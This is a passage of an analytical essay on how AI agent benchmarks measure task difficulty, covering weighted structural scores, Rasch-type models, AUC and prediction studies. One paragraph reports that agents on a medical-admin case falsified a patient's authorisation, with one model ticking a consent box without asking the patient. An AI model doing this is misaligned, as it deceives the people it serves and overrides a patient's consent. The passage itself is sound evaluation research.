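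Some dimensions are also much easier to isolate than others. A builder can add a pop-up or change a theme without affecting the correct answer, but making the reasoning harder usually changes the problem itself. On the wedding site, adding a preference for a Saturday left only one date that fully satisfied the user. Visual complexity would be easier to isolate there because the Generation Agent draws the price calendar and the bloom chart from data. It could print the same data as text in a second version, with the same dates, form and confirmation code. If agents did equally well on both versions, the charts would not be what makes the task hard. If they did better with text, the charts would be the most likely reason, although the text might also make the key dates easier to find and so lower the information complexity.

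## What does a weighted sum of structural features measure?

A score such as Σ wᵢdᵢ combines several features of a task into one number. It measures difficulty only if each feature makes the task harder by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. BABA-Bench is a good place to check this because its formula, the inputs for every case and the agents' results are public.

### A formula with published weights

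Vasudevan and colleagues score each of their 47 patient cases with

S = 3F + 4R + 2A + U.

F is the total severity of the friction in the case, such as delays, deadlines and decoy parties that waste the agent's time. R is the number of genuine parties, such as a clinic or an insurer, that the agent can't contact on the first day. A is the number of required outcomes that are actions or form submissions. U is the number of permissions that the agent lacks at the start. A case is light if S is below 23, standard if it is from 23 to 35, and hard if it is 36 or above.

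| | Case 0b54c25c | Case 0614efce |
|---|---|---|
| F, friction | 7 | 5 |
| R, parties out of reach | 3 | 2 |
| A, actions and forms | 0 | 3 |
| U, missing permissions | 3 | 4 |
| **S** | **36 (hard)** | **33 (standard)** |
| Sum with equal weights | 13 | 14 |
| Runs passed, 14 models | 22 of 42 | 11 of 42 |

Equal weights reverse the order and fit the results better, since agents passed the "hard" case twice as often as the "standard" one. For another pair, S fits better. Case 539f05bf has an S of 40 and an equal-weight sum of 13, so equal weights would also rank it as easier than 0614efce, but agents passed it in only 3 of 42 runs.

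### Weights as exchange rates

A weighted sum sets how much each feature counts relative to the others. In BABA-Bench, one party out of reach counts as much as four missing permissions or two required actions. Vasudevan and colleagues don't derive these ratios, and it is hard to see how anyone could without looking at results, because parties and permissions have no common unit.

The weights in a sum express trade-offs between features, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns against the common practice of taking the largest weight to mark the most important feature. A feature's influence on the ranking also depends on how much it varies. In BABA-Bench, R (parties out of reach) has the largest weight but runs only from 0 to 5, while F (friction) runs from 1 to 16. Across the 47 cases, F supplies 55% of all the points and R supplies 25%. The total score,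 S, has a correlation of 0.86 with F alone, so it is largely a measure of friction.

Features with equal weights can still have unequal influence on a score. *BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,534 questions about databases, which the models answered by writing either an SQL query or code for pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Each question's complexity score is the plain sum of eight counts taken from the correct SQL query, including its columns, tables, joins and subqueries. The number of columns has a standard deviation of 2.1 and the number of subqueries only 0.4, so columns do far more than subqueries to determine which questions score high.

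### Equal steps on a rating scale

A sum also requires the intervals between values to be meaningful. F adds severity levels, so one problem of severity 3 counts as much as three of severity 1. If the levels only rank problems, they could equally well be numbered 1, 2 and 4. Case 9cc0980f has an S of 35, the highest standard score. If one of its problems had severity 3, the new numbering would raise S to 38 and make the case hard, even though the case itself would be the same.

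A score from outside benchmarking shows how arbitrary such steps can be. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe a framework that runs agents on small language models. It scores each request from 0 to 10 to decide whether one agent should handle it or several should share it. Two of its five factors work like this:

| Factor | Weight | How the program assigns points |
|---|---|---|
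| Length | 0.15 | 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with thresholds at 20, 50, 100 and 200 words |
| Reasoning | 0.20 | 3 for words such as "list", 5 for "explain", 7 for "compare", 9 for "design" |

Crossing any length threshold adds 0.3 to the score, whether the request grows from 20 words to 21 or from 200 to 201. Replacing "explain" with "compare" adds 0.4. A request to compare two prices therefore gets more reasoning points than a request to explain general relativity. The weights came from tuning, but changing a factor's weight cannot correct the relative spacing between its levels.

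The other three terms in BABA-Bench are counts, which have a natural unit, but equal steps in a count may not be equal steps in difficulty. An agent that has tracked down four clinics may find the fifth easily, or it may be running out of its 150 actions by then.

### Counting the same thing twice

In BIRD-Persona, the average query uses 1.96 tables and 0.96 joins. These averages differ by exactly one because linking two tables usually takes one join and linking three takes two. Adding a table to a query therefore raises the score by at least two points for a single complication. EntWorld's table, relational and SQL factors overlap in the same way.

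Counting a complication twice has the same effect as doubling its weight. This mostly affects interpretation, because the published weights no longer show how much each complication counts.

Two correlated features do not necessarily count the same difficulty twice. Across BABA-Bench's cases, parties out of reach and missing permissions have a correlation of 0.65, because an agent often needs the patient's consent before it can deal with a newly found party. But finding a clinic's phone number and obtaining the patient's consent are separate jobs, and an agent can do one and forget the other. Vasudevan and colleagues also avoid one overlap by leaving decoy parties out of R and U, because those parties count towards friction.

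### Sums that compensate and rules that don't

In a weighted sum, a high value on one feature can make up for a low value on another, which is called compensation. For example, case 0b54c25c is hard although none of its required outcomes is an action or a form. A builder who doesn't want compensation can require a task to meet several conditions at once.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AXIS*, did this for 50 tasks in Microsoft Word. A task is at the higher of their two levels only if it meets all three of these conditions:

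- It takes at least three interactions with the interface.
- It uses a control more than two levels deep in the menus.
- It requires at least one switch between ribbon tabs, such as from Home to Insert.

Under this rule, a task with twenty clicks on a single tab stays at the lower level. In practice, the extra conditions mattered only for the 23 tasks with three steps, of which 14 stayed at the lower level and nine moved up. All 12 shorter tasks were at the lower level, and all 15 longer ones were at the higher level.

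Neither kind of rule is right in general. Requiring all three conditions makes sense if an agent can cope with one complication at a time but not with several together, while a sum makes sense if each complication adds its own risk of failure. Neither represents an agent that can't draw a shape, because that single feature then determines the result.

The BABA-Bench results don't favour either approach. Agents passed 15.5% of their runs on the twelve cases with at least the median value on all four components, and 17.3% on the twelve cases with the highest S. Seven cases are in both groups, and the groups are too small for this difference to be meaningful.

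### Whether the agent meets the features

Both kinds of rule assume that the agent encounters the features while doing the task. AXIS is an agent that calls Word's functions through code where it can and clicks only where it can't. To highlight a phrase, a clicking agent selects the text, opens the Home tab and presses the highlight button. AXIS selects the text and sets one property, without opening the tab.

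Lu and colleagues had 20 people use AXIS and a clicking agent on five tasks. The clicking agent's success rate fell from 75% at the lower difficulty level to 45% at the higher one, while AXIS's fell only from 98.3% to 95%. Five tasks are very few, but we would expect this result if menu depth and tab switches affect only an agent that uses menus and tabs.

EntWorld's score may have a similar problem. Mo and colleagues calculate it from a database query that the agent never sees. A task whose query has three joins might require the agent to search three pages, or only one if the software already displays the joined records together.

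A score can also omit something that affects difficulty more than any feature it includes. Hill and colleagues provided two further versions of every question, one in ordinary business language and one that names the tables, columns and conditions. Both versions have the same correct query, so any complexity score computed from the query is the same for both. Yet models writing SQL answered 56.1% of the questions correctly in business language and 88.9% in technical language. The technical versions are about four times as long and contain more information, so the 33-point difference is not purely an effect of style.

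Vasudevan and colleagues saw a similar effect in BABA-Bench when they gave two models a route that solves each case. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 44.0% to 97.2%. Each case kept the same friction, parties, actions and permissions, so its S did not change. The features evidently cause few failures once the agent knows the route, so if they make a case hard, they do so by making the route hard to find.

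It is doubtful that friction makes the cases harder. Vasudevan and colleagues removed all of it and ran the same two models again. Setting F to zero lowers the average S from 37 to 17 and leaves only one of the 23 hard cases hard, so pass rates should have risen sharply. Instead, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 31 of 141 runs, down from 42, and Muse Spark 1.2 passed 46, down from 62. They suggest that some friction gives the agent useful information or changes its route. They conclude that friction makes the cases realistic but doesn't control their difficulty, though it contributes more than half the points in their difficulty score.

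### When adding is right

There is one situation in which a weighted sum follows from how tasks fail. Suppose that a task has five steps, that the agent has an 80% chance of completing each, that failures are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. The agent's chance of success is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₅.

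Each step then contributes −ln 0.8 = 0.223 to the difficulty. The total is 1.116, and e^−1.116 gives back the 33%.

If a task contains several kinds of step, the weight of each kind is the negative natural logarithm of its success rate. For example, if an agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary clicks and 80% of date fields, a click has a weight of 0.020 and a date field 0.223, so one date field is about as hard as eleven clicks. A task with ten clicks and one date field has a difficulty of 0.425, which corresponds to a success rate of 65%. The relative weights are based on measured success rates, equal increases in difficulty reduce the success rate by the same proportion, and anyone can test the score by running the agent.

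This model also limits compensation, because a step that the agent never completes has an infinite weight, and no number of easy steps can make up for it. Finite weights, such as BABA-Bench's 3, 4, 2 and 1, set no such limit.

The required independence is a strong assumption because agents often repeat the same mistake. In BABA-Bench, a permission failure in one of a model's three runs on a case recurred in at least one other run 68% of the time. In seven hard cases, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs but never fully passed, and almost all the permission failures in each case involved the same permission. A count of missing permissions gives that permission the same weight as any other.

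In case 8e11c075, a patient wants a mobility scooter. Missing permissions contribute 2 of the case's 43 points, but sixteen runs reached every outcome and all sixteen failed because the agent falsified the patient's authorisation on the same consent form. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, without asking the patient.

Agents can also recover from errors, which breaks the assumption that one failure ends the attempt. Whether features interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. In an invented example, a delay halves an agent's pass rate from 80% to 40%, and a hidden contact halves it again to 20%. The delay lowers the pass rate by 40 percentage points and the hidden contact by only 20, so the effects seem to interact. But each lowers the natural logarithm of the pass rate by 0.69, so on that scale the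 effects add. A builder who publishes a weighted sum without saying how it relates to success rates leaves the intended scale unspecified.

Some interactions don't depend on such a choice. In BIRD-Persona, Hill and colleagues estimated how features change the odds of a correct answer. Subqueries made SQL answers less likely to be correct for all nine models, but did less harm when the model wrote pandas code. Extra columns widened the gap in favour of SQL for eight of the nine. The weight of a subquery relative to a column therefore depends on whether the model writes SQL or pandas, so no single set of weights fits both.

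### Why rough weights can still work

A weighted sum can work better than these objections suggest. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared expert judgement with simple sums in tasks such as predicting students' grades. Sums with equal weights did better than the experts, and sums with random weights also did better on average, as long as each weight had the right sign. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it. Howard Wainer (1976) had already argued, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, that replacing the best-fitting weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The loss is especially small when the features tend to rise together, because a task that scores high on one feature then tends to score high on the others, so almost any weights give it a high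 total.

BABA-Bench supports this defence. All four components correlate positively with each other, and S correlates at 0.99 with their unweighted sum. If the cases were relabelled by unweighted sum, with the top 23 as hard and the bottom nine as light, the light group would stay the same and 21 of the hard cases would stay hard. The pair at the start of this section reverses only because both cases are close to the boundary.

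The choice of weights also makes little difference to how well the sum tracks agents' results:

| Weights for F, R, A and U | Correlation with pass rate across the 47 cases |
|---|---|
| Published: 3, 4, 2, 1 | −0.58 |
| Equal | −0.56 |
| Equal, after giving every component the same spread | −0.52 |
| Best fit to these results | −0.61 |
| Friction alone | −0.55 |

The best-fitting weights are derived from the same results they are used to predict, so their accuracy is overstated. EntWorld's failure to publish its weights may therefore matter less than it seems, and the equal weights in ComponentBench's audit are a reasonable starting point.

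However, Dawes's argument requires every weight to have the right sign, which is a problem for friction. Cases with more friction do have lower pass rates, but removing the friction didn't raise them, probably because complicated cases tend to have more friction and are hard for other reasons. Friction is then useful for predicting which existing cases agents will fail, but adding delays to an easy case probably wouldn't make it hard.

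### A score that makes no prediction

Another defence is that a structural score only describes a task. BABA-Bench's bands don't depend on model results, so those results can't show that the bands are wrong.

On this view the weights are part of a definition, so they need no evidence. But a builder still has to explain what the sum is for, because the four separate numbers describe a case more fully. Balancing a benchmark between simple and elaborate cases is a good use, and "structural complexity" would be a good name for the sum.

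This defence is harder to maintain when a paper calls the bands light, standard and hard and uses them to interpret agents' behaviour. Vasudevan and colleagues report that, among runs that reached every outcome, agents broke a rule in 11% on light cases, 24% on standard cases and 45% on hard ones. They describe this as a gap that grows with difficulty. That is a claim about agents, so the score has to predict something about them.

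### Estimating the weights from results

Psychologists developed a method for this problem half a century ago. Gerhard Fischer (1973), in *The Linear Logistic Test Model as an Instrument in Educational Research*, analysed calculus problems by the rules of differentiation that each one requires. Instead of choosing a weight for each rule, Fischer estimated the weights from students' answers. Applied to agents, the model is

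log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β, with β = η₁q₁ + η₂q₂ + … + c,

where p is the probability that an agent passes a task, θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. Each q is the amount of one feature in the task, each η is that feature's estimated weight, and c fixes the zero point.

In an invented example, an unreachable party has a weight of 0.4, a missing permission has a weight of 0.1, and c is 0. A case with three unreachable parties and two missing permissions has a difficulty of 1.4. An agent with an ability of 2 passes it 65% of the time, and one with an ability of 0 passes it 20% of the time. Adding a fourth unreachable party raises the difficulty to 1.8 and lowers the pass rates to 55% and 14%. The weight is the same for both agents, but the stronger agent's pass rate falls by more percentage points.

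Fischer's model can also be used to test the sum, by comparing how well it explains the results with how well the Rasch model does. The Rasch model gives every task its own difficulty without any formula. For BABA-Bench, it would estimate 46 difficulties, while Fischer's model would estimate only four weights. If the four weights explain the 1,974 runs almost as well, the sum captures what makes the cases hard. If they do much worse, either some features are missing or their effects aren't additive. Repeated runs by the same AI model tend to agree, so the standard test would reject the sum too readily unless it were adjusted for this.

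Vasudevan and colleagues don't report such an analysis, but an ordinary linear regression on their published pass rates gives a rough idea of what it would show.

| Component | Published weight | Change in pass rate per unit (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, friction | 3 | −3.3 | 1.1 |
| R, parties out of reach | 4 | −3.3 | 3.0 |
| A, actions and forms | 2 | −4.8 | 2.8 |
| U, missing permissions | 1 | +1.8 | 2.3 |

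Only the estimate for friction is clearly different from zero. The estimate for permissions has the wrong sign, though that could easily be due to chance. Forty-seven cases are too few to determine four weights, so the results neither confirm the ratio 3 : 4 : 2 : 1 nor rule it out.

The published weights account for 33% of the variation in pass rates between cases, and the best-fitting weights account for 38%. Chance differences between runs account for about 5%, so more than half the variation comes from something that no weighted sum of these four features can capture. Case 260a783d is an extreme example. It has no parties out of reach, no required actions and no missing permissions, and its S of 15 classes it as light. Agents passed it in 5 of 42 runs, a lower rate than on ten of the 23 hard cases.

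Better features would therefore help more than better weights. One candidate is the length of the route that Vasudevan and colleagues' verifier found for each case. On its own, this length has a rank correlation of −0.69 with the pass rate, compared with −0.58 for S. The route for case 260a783d takes 16 operations, the most of any light case, which may partly explain why agents fail it.

Hill and colleagues come closest to Fischer's method. For each of their nine models, they fitted a logistic regression with a separate term for every question, which absorbs any difficulty the measured features don't explain. The main version uses the complexity score as a single number, and higher scores went with fewer correct answers in all nine models. A second version replaces the score with separate terms for subqueries, columns, scalar functions and joins. Only this version showed that subqueries and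 columns affect SQL and pandas differently. Neither version estimates all eight weights. The 1,517 usable questions, compared with BABA-Bench's 47 cases, should be enough to try, although the numbers of tables and joins are so closely correlated that the regression could hardly separate their effects.

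## How well do difficulty measures predict which tasks agents fail?

A difficulty label predicts failure only if agents fail more often on the tasks it rates as harder. Testing this requires measuring how hard each task was for agents, but a raw failure rate overstates a task's difficulty if only weak agents have tried it.

### The Rasch model

In the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of success depends only on the difference between an agent's ability θ and a task's difficulty β:

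P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

An agent passes a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. An agent with an ability of 1 passes a task of difficulty 0 in 73% of attempts and a task of difficulty 2 in 27%.

Suppose one group of agents attempts task A, another attempts task B, and half of each group passes. If A's agents all have an ability of 2 and B's all have an ability of 0, the model gives A a difficulty of 2 and B a difficulty of 0, although their failure rates are identical. The abilities have to be estimated from other tasks that both groups attempted, because otherwise they wouldn't be on a common scale.

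Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the model to results from 17 agent benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, office work and web navigation. Only about a tenth of the possible agent-task pairs had a result, so comparing raw failure rates would have been unreliable.

### What the estimate absorbs

A task's estimated difficulty, β, reflects everything that affects how often agents fail it, which Krsteski and Meyer say includes feasibility, the strictness of the check, familiarity and noise. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a program. One task has a success rate of 9.0% and a β of 2.58, which probably overstates how hard the programming is, because an OpenAI audit found that the task's description leaves out necessary information. The other has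 a success rate of 71.8% and a β of −2.35, which probably understates how hard the programming is, because the audit discusses it as a task that models may have seen in training.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer et al., 2026) measured how strictness affects benchmarks that apply several checks to each task. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, has about 60 checks per task, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them. The average run passed 29.3% of its checks, but only 0.17% of runs passed every one. If passing half the checks had been enough, 30.3% of runs would have succeeded, and the tasks' estimated difficulties would have been much lower for the same work. The ranking of the five agents hardly changed, so a sensible ranking doesn't show that the checks are reasonable.

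### What WebForge's three levels show

Yuan and colleagues tested 14 configurations on WebForge's 934 tasks: 12 models, two of which they also ran without screenshots.

| Planned level | Mean accuracy | Tasks that at least one configuration solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 76.5% |

Accuracy falls from each level to the next for all 14 configurations, so the levels clearly have some predictive value. In the last column, Levels 1 and 2 differ by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Weaker models apparently fail Level 2 tasks that stronger ones can solve. The values in this column also depend on the number of configurations, since adding one can raise them but never lower them.

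Telling three broad levels apart is an easy test, though. The level rules raise several dimensions together, so Level 3 tasks differ from Level 1 tasks in almost every way that could affect difficulty. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 12.2 browser actions on Level 1 tasks and 44.6 on Level 3 tasks, so a step count might have separated easy tasks from hard ones just as well.

The levels also can't predict which of two tasks at the same level agents will fail more often, and a third of all task pairs in the benchmark share a level. The seven values of a Level 3 task can add up to anything from 13 to 19. If agents failed tasks with a total of 19 no more often than tasks with a total of 13, knowing the total would not improve predictions based on the level. Yuan and colleagues have the results to make this comparison but don't report it.

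### Measuring how good a prediction is

Studies of difficulty prediction often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). Across all possible pairs of one successful run and one failed run, the AUC is the share in which the predictor gave the successful run the higher chance of success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only these rates gives every run of a task the same score. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success belongs to the easier task and the failure to the harder one. Another 18 pairs are ties within one task,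 and one pair is the wrong way round, so

AUC = (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

The predictor can't tell which attempt at a task will fail, but a difficulty label doesn't have to.

For an agent whose pass rates match WebForge's averages, the planned level alone gives an AUC of about 0.70. Failure rates rise more steeply with difficulty on LiveClawBench, a benchmark of 134 tasks in ten domains. Its builders sorted the tasks into three tiers, on which agents failed 31.3%, 71.0% and 96.2% of their runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that tier and domain together gave an AUC of 0.826 across 17 models.

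An AUC can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the tasks. When the runs come from several agents, the successful ones tend to come from the stronger agents. Krsteski and Meyer demonstrated this by combining the same estimated abilities with different sets of difficulty values:

| Difficulty values | AUC |
|---|---|
| The same value for every task | 0.715 |
| The average difficulty of the task's benchmark | 0.806 |
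| Rasch estimates from the results themselves | 0.937 |

The first row contains no information about difficulty. An AUC of 0.8 may therefore be good in a study of one agent, where the baseline is 0.5, but unimpressive in a study of hundreds of agents. Calculating the rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty within each benchmark avoids this problem.

### Predicting difficulty without running agents

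Four studies from 2026 predict task difficulty without running agents on the tasks, but their predictors are trained on agents' results on other tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer worked with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. They standardised the Rasch difficulties within each benchmark, so a predictor gains nothing from recognising which benchmark a task belongs to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task's description and wrote out its reasoning. Krsteski and Meyer then ran small language models on this text and recorded the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of each next-word prediction. The full set of features also included structural properties of the description and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The table gives the rank correlations with observed difficulty.

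| Features | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | Tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description (baseline) | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.399 is real but modest. In a similar test, the full set put 68% of task pairs from the same benchmark in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar benchmarks the figure was 60%, and results varied so much between benchmarks that the ranking was probably no better than chance on some of them. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the method processes only about 4 million tokens (short pieces of text) for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running agents ten times on each task.

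In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) studied four coding benchmarks. Their predictor combines an agent's known ability with the predicted difficulty of a new task. In one version, a language model rates the task on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. The model can use the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution. The baseline uses each agent's average success rate on other tasks as its prediction, and the upper bound uses Rasch difficulties estimated from results that include the tasks being predicted.

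| Benchmark | Baseline AUC | Problem statement only | All four sources | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

With all four sources, the predictor closes 28% to 56% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. Ge and colleagues also predicted results on whole benchmarks that they had left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was 0.696, compared with a baseline of 0.571. They recommend treating such predictions as a rough first estimate.

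Krsteski and colleagues ran a simpler test, using only embeddings of the task text to predict difficulty, on 9,299 tasks from Messier, which collects results from 30 benchmarks. Within benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was 0.263 when the text contained only the task's instruction. It rose to 0.298 when the text also described the environment and available actions and included the correct answer. The baseline, which predicts each benchmark's average, scored −0.081.

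*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) reports the highest AUC, from a study of 45,769 coding tasks. A single agent had attempted each task about five times on average. The study used 54 features, all calculated without a language model as a judge. Some describe the reference solution, such as how many separate edits it makes. Others describe the repository (the files the agent has to search) or the wording of the request. On 9,154 held-out tasks, the features predicted whether at least one attempt would succeed with an AUC of 0.863, against a baseline of 0.5. Used alone, solution features reached 0.846, repository features 0.839, and wording features only 0.599. The exact pass rate was harder to predict, and the features explained 41% of its variation.

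Two of these studies concern coding alone, and graphical interfaces play a small part in the other two. Online-Mind2Web is the only one of Krsteski and Meyer's 17 benchmarks that focuses on web navigation, and four web and desktop benchmarks supply about 7% of Messier's tasks. The correlations are averages over all subject areas, so they could be much higher or lower for graphical interface tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that the close link between human completion time and agents' success on software tasks carries over only partially to computer use. The number of separate edits in a solution also has no obvious counterpart in web tasks.

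### How much comes from knowing a task's origin

In Krsteski and Meyer's comparison, using each benchmark's average difficulty instead of one value for all tasks raises the AUC from 0.715 to 0.806. This is 41% of the gain from knowing every task's estimated difficulty, and it requires no information about individual tasks. In Messier, too, the benchmark's average alone predicts almost as well as all the text. Before standardisation, its rank correlation with observed difficulty is 0.465, compared with 0.508 for the predictor that uses all the text. But a benchmark's average doesn't help a builder choose between candidate tasks for that benchmark.

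Al-Haque and Johnson's 0.863 may include a similar effect. Their tasks come from two collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-rebench, and cover 1,553 repositories, with an average of about 29 tasks per repository. They held out individual tasks but not whole repositories, so most held-out tasks probably share a repository with tasks in the training data. The predictor can then use the exact number of files and folders to identify the repository and base its prediction on how often the agent succeeded there, without learning anything about why large repositories are difficult.

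Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the outcomes of runs by the same language model on SWE-rebench tasks alone, using the repository name and request text, and got an AUC of only 0.616. If knowing the repository helps so little within one collection, much of the 0.839 AUC from repository features may come from telling the two collections apart. The comparison isn't exact, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted single runs and used different features. Al-Haque and Johnson could settle the question by testing each collection separately and holding out whole repositories.

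### Which features exist before generation

Methods that predict difficulty without running agents may still need a finished task. Al-Haque and Johnson's strongest features come from the reference solution, so someone has to write and solve the task first. Predictions can get worse without the solution, tests and code. Ge and colleagues found that using only the problem statement lowered the AUC from 0.845 to 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. On GSO, where agents try to make programs faster, it left the predictor slightly below the baseline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it made almost no difference.

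Generated web tasks are better suited to prediction because their solutions are often available early in the generation process. EntWorld's generator writes each question together with the database query that yields its answer, and WebForge's Plan Agent lists the solution steps before the site is built. A predictor could use the query or steps to reject a planned task that looks too easy. It would still miss any difficulty added during construction, such as the wedding site's awkward date field.

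Some features are also more useful than others for generating tasks. A builder can ask for a solution with six separate edits or a route through nine pages. It is much less practical to ask for a task that raises a small language model's uncertainty, so entropy is better suited to sorting finished tasks than to designing new ones.

### Choosing hard tasks by their failures

Instead of predicting difficulty, benchmark builders can also call a task hard because models failed it. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), which tests whether a separate planning step helps web agents, grades tasks this way. A simple agent without a planner attempts each task 25 times, five times with each of five language models. The hardest tasks are those it never solves. This grading suits the paper's purpose because a task the simple agent already solves can't show that planning makes new tasks achievable. But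 the label reflects only those five models' results, so citing their low scores as evidence that the tasks are hard would be circular.

Some of the selected tasks will also be there by bad luck. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it fails 25 times in a row with probability

0.9^25 = 0.07.

The same agent would solve a few of these supposedly impossible tasks on a rerun. Researchers testing a new planning method would wrongly attribute those successes to the method unless they also reran the old agent.

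Selecting tasks that one model failed can also make equally good models look different. In a hypothetical example, models A and B each pass 60 of 100 tasks, including 45 that both pass. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 40 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% on the new benchmark and B scores 37.5%, because B passed 15 of the 40.

Broken tasks are another problem, because a task that nobody can pass always survives the selection. In an audit that Krsteski and Meyer cite, OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that models frequently failed and found material problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them.

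Krsteski and Meyer suggest subtracting a task's predicted difficulty from its observed difficulty. A large positive gap would point to a broken task, and a negative gap to one that models have seen before. The gaps for their two examples, +1.41 and −0.56, are consistent with the audit. However, the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so the difference between the gaps comes entirely from the agents' results, and the examples don't show that the prediction adds anything.

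Guan and colleagues avoided part of the problem by generating new tasks for ComponentBench's hard set instead of reusing the failed ones, so no task was included because a model had failed it by chance. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the first round. Working from screenshots alone, it passed 65.4% of the hard tasks, compared with 60.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which was in the first round. The hard set is therefore also difficult for a model whose failures didn't influence it. Guan and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark, so it is unknown how much harder the set is for that model than ordinary tasks. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash may also be partly due to the selection.

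### Planned levels against structural scores

The most informative test would rate the same tasks by both planned level and structural score, then compare how well each predicts failure. No published study appears to have done this for web or computer-use agents. ComponentBench comes closest, but Guan and colleagues report results only for its planned ratings. Average pass rates fall from 87.3% in the easiest planned tier to 65.2% in the hardest.

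Existing data would allow a smaller test. Messier includes results from ten agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, which sets difficulty levels by the number of steps in a human reference path. A researcher could estimate Rasch difficulties from these results and check whether, within each level, tasks with longer paths have higher estimated difficulty. People who had not seen the paths could then rate the same tasks from their instructions. These ratings would substitute for planned levels, and the researcher could compare their predictions with those based on path length. With ten results per task, a pass rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank individual tasks but probably precise enough to detect a clear trend across all 300.

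## Is a task equally hard for every agent and for people?

The Rasch model gives each task a single difficulty that applies to every agent, so if filtering a table is harder than moving a slider for one agent, it must be harder for all of them. Giving a task a single difficulty label based on its structure relies on the same assumption. The clearest evidence against this assumption is a reversal, in which one kind of task is harder than another for some agents but easier for others.

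### Human time as a scale

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, skilled professionals attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take people two hours, however long the agent itself works.

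With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for the slope, the curve is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

This resembles the Rasch model, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of estimating each task's difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for software tasks, so each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would pass 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

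The scale is valid only if the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether agents fail it. METR found that it does on its own software tasks and on a set of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, a small set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures well but predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, only weakly.

Even for software tasks, the time a person needs is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third and always failed about a third. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks.

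For the original OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success rates fell with task length as they did for software tasks. Under that assumption, computer-use horizons in early 2025 were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A task that takes a person an hour would therefore be much harder for agents if it involved using a desktop than if it involved software or reasoning. METR did not test whether longer desktop tasks were harder than shorter ones.

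### Long tasks and hard tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* compares difficulty for people with difficulty for agents on its 108 tasks. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, giving ranges such as 10 to 30 minutes. The benchmark uses the midpoint of the range, or the geometric mean of the two midpoints when the annotators differ. It rates a task easy for agents if five models' average partial-credit score is above 0.7, medium if it is 0.3 to 0.7, and hard if it is below 0.3.

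| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Hard for agents |
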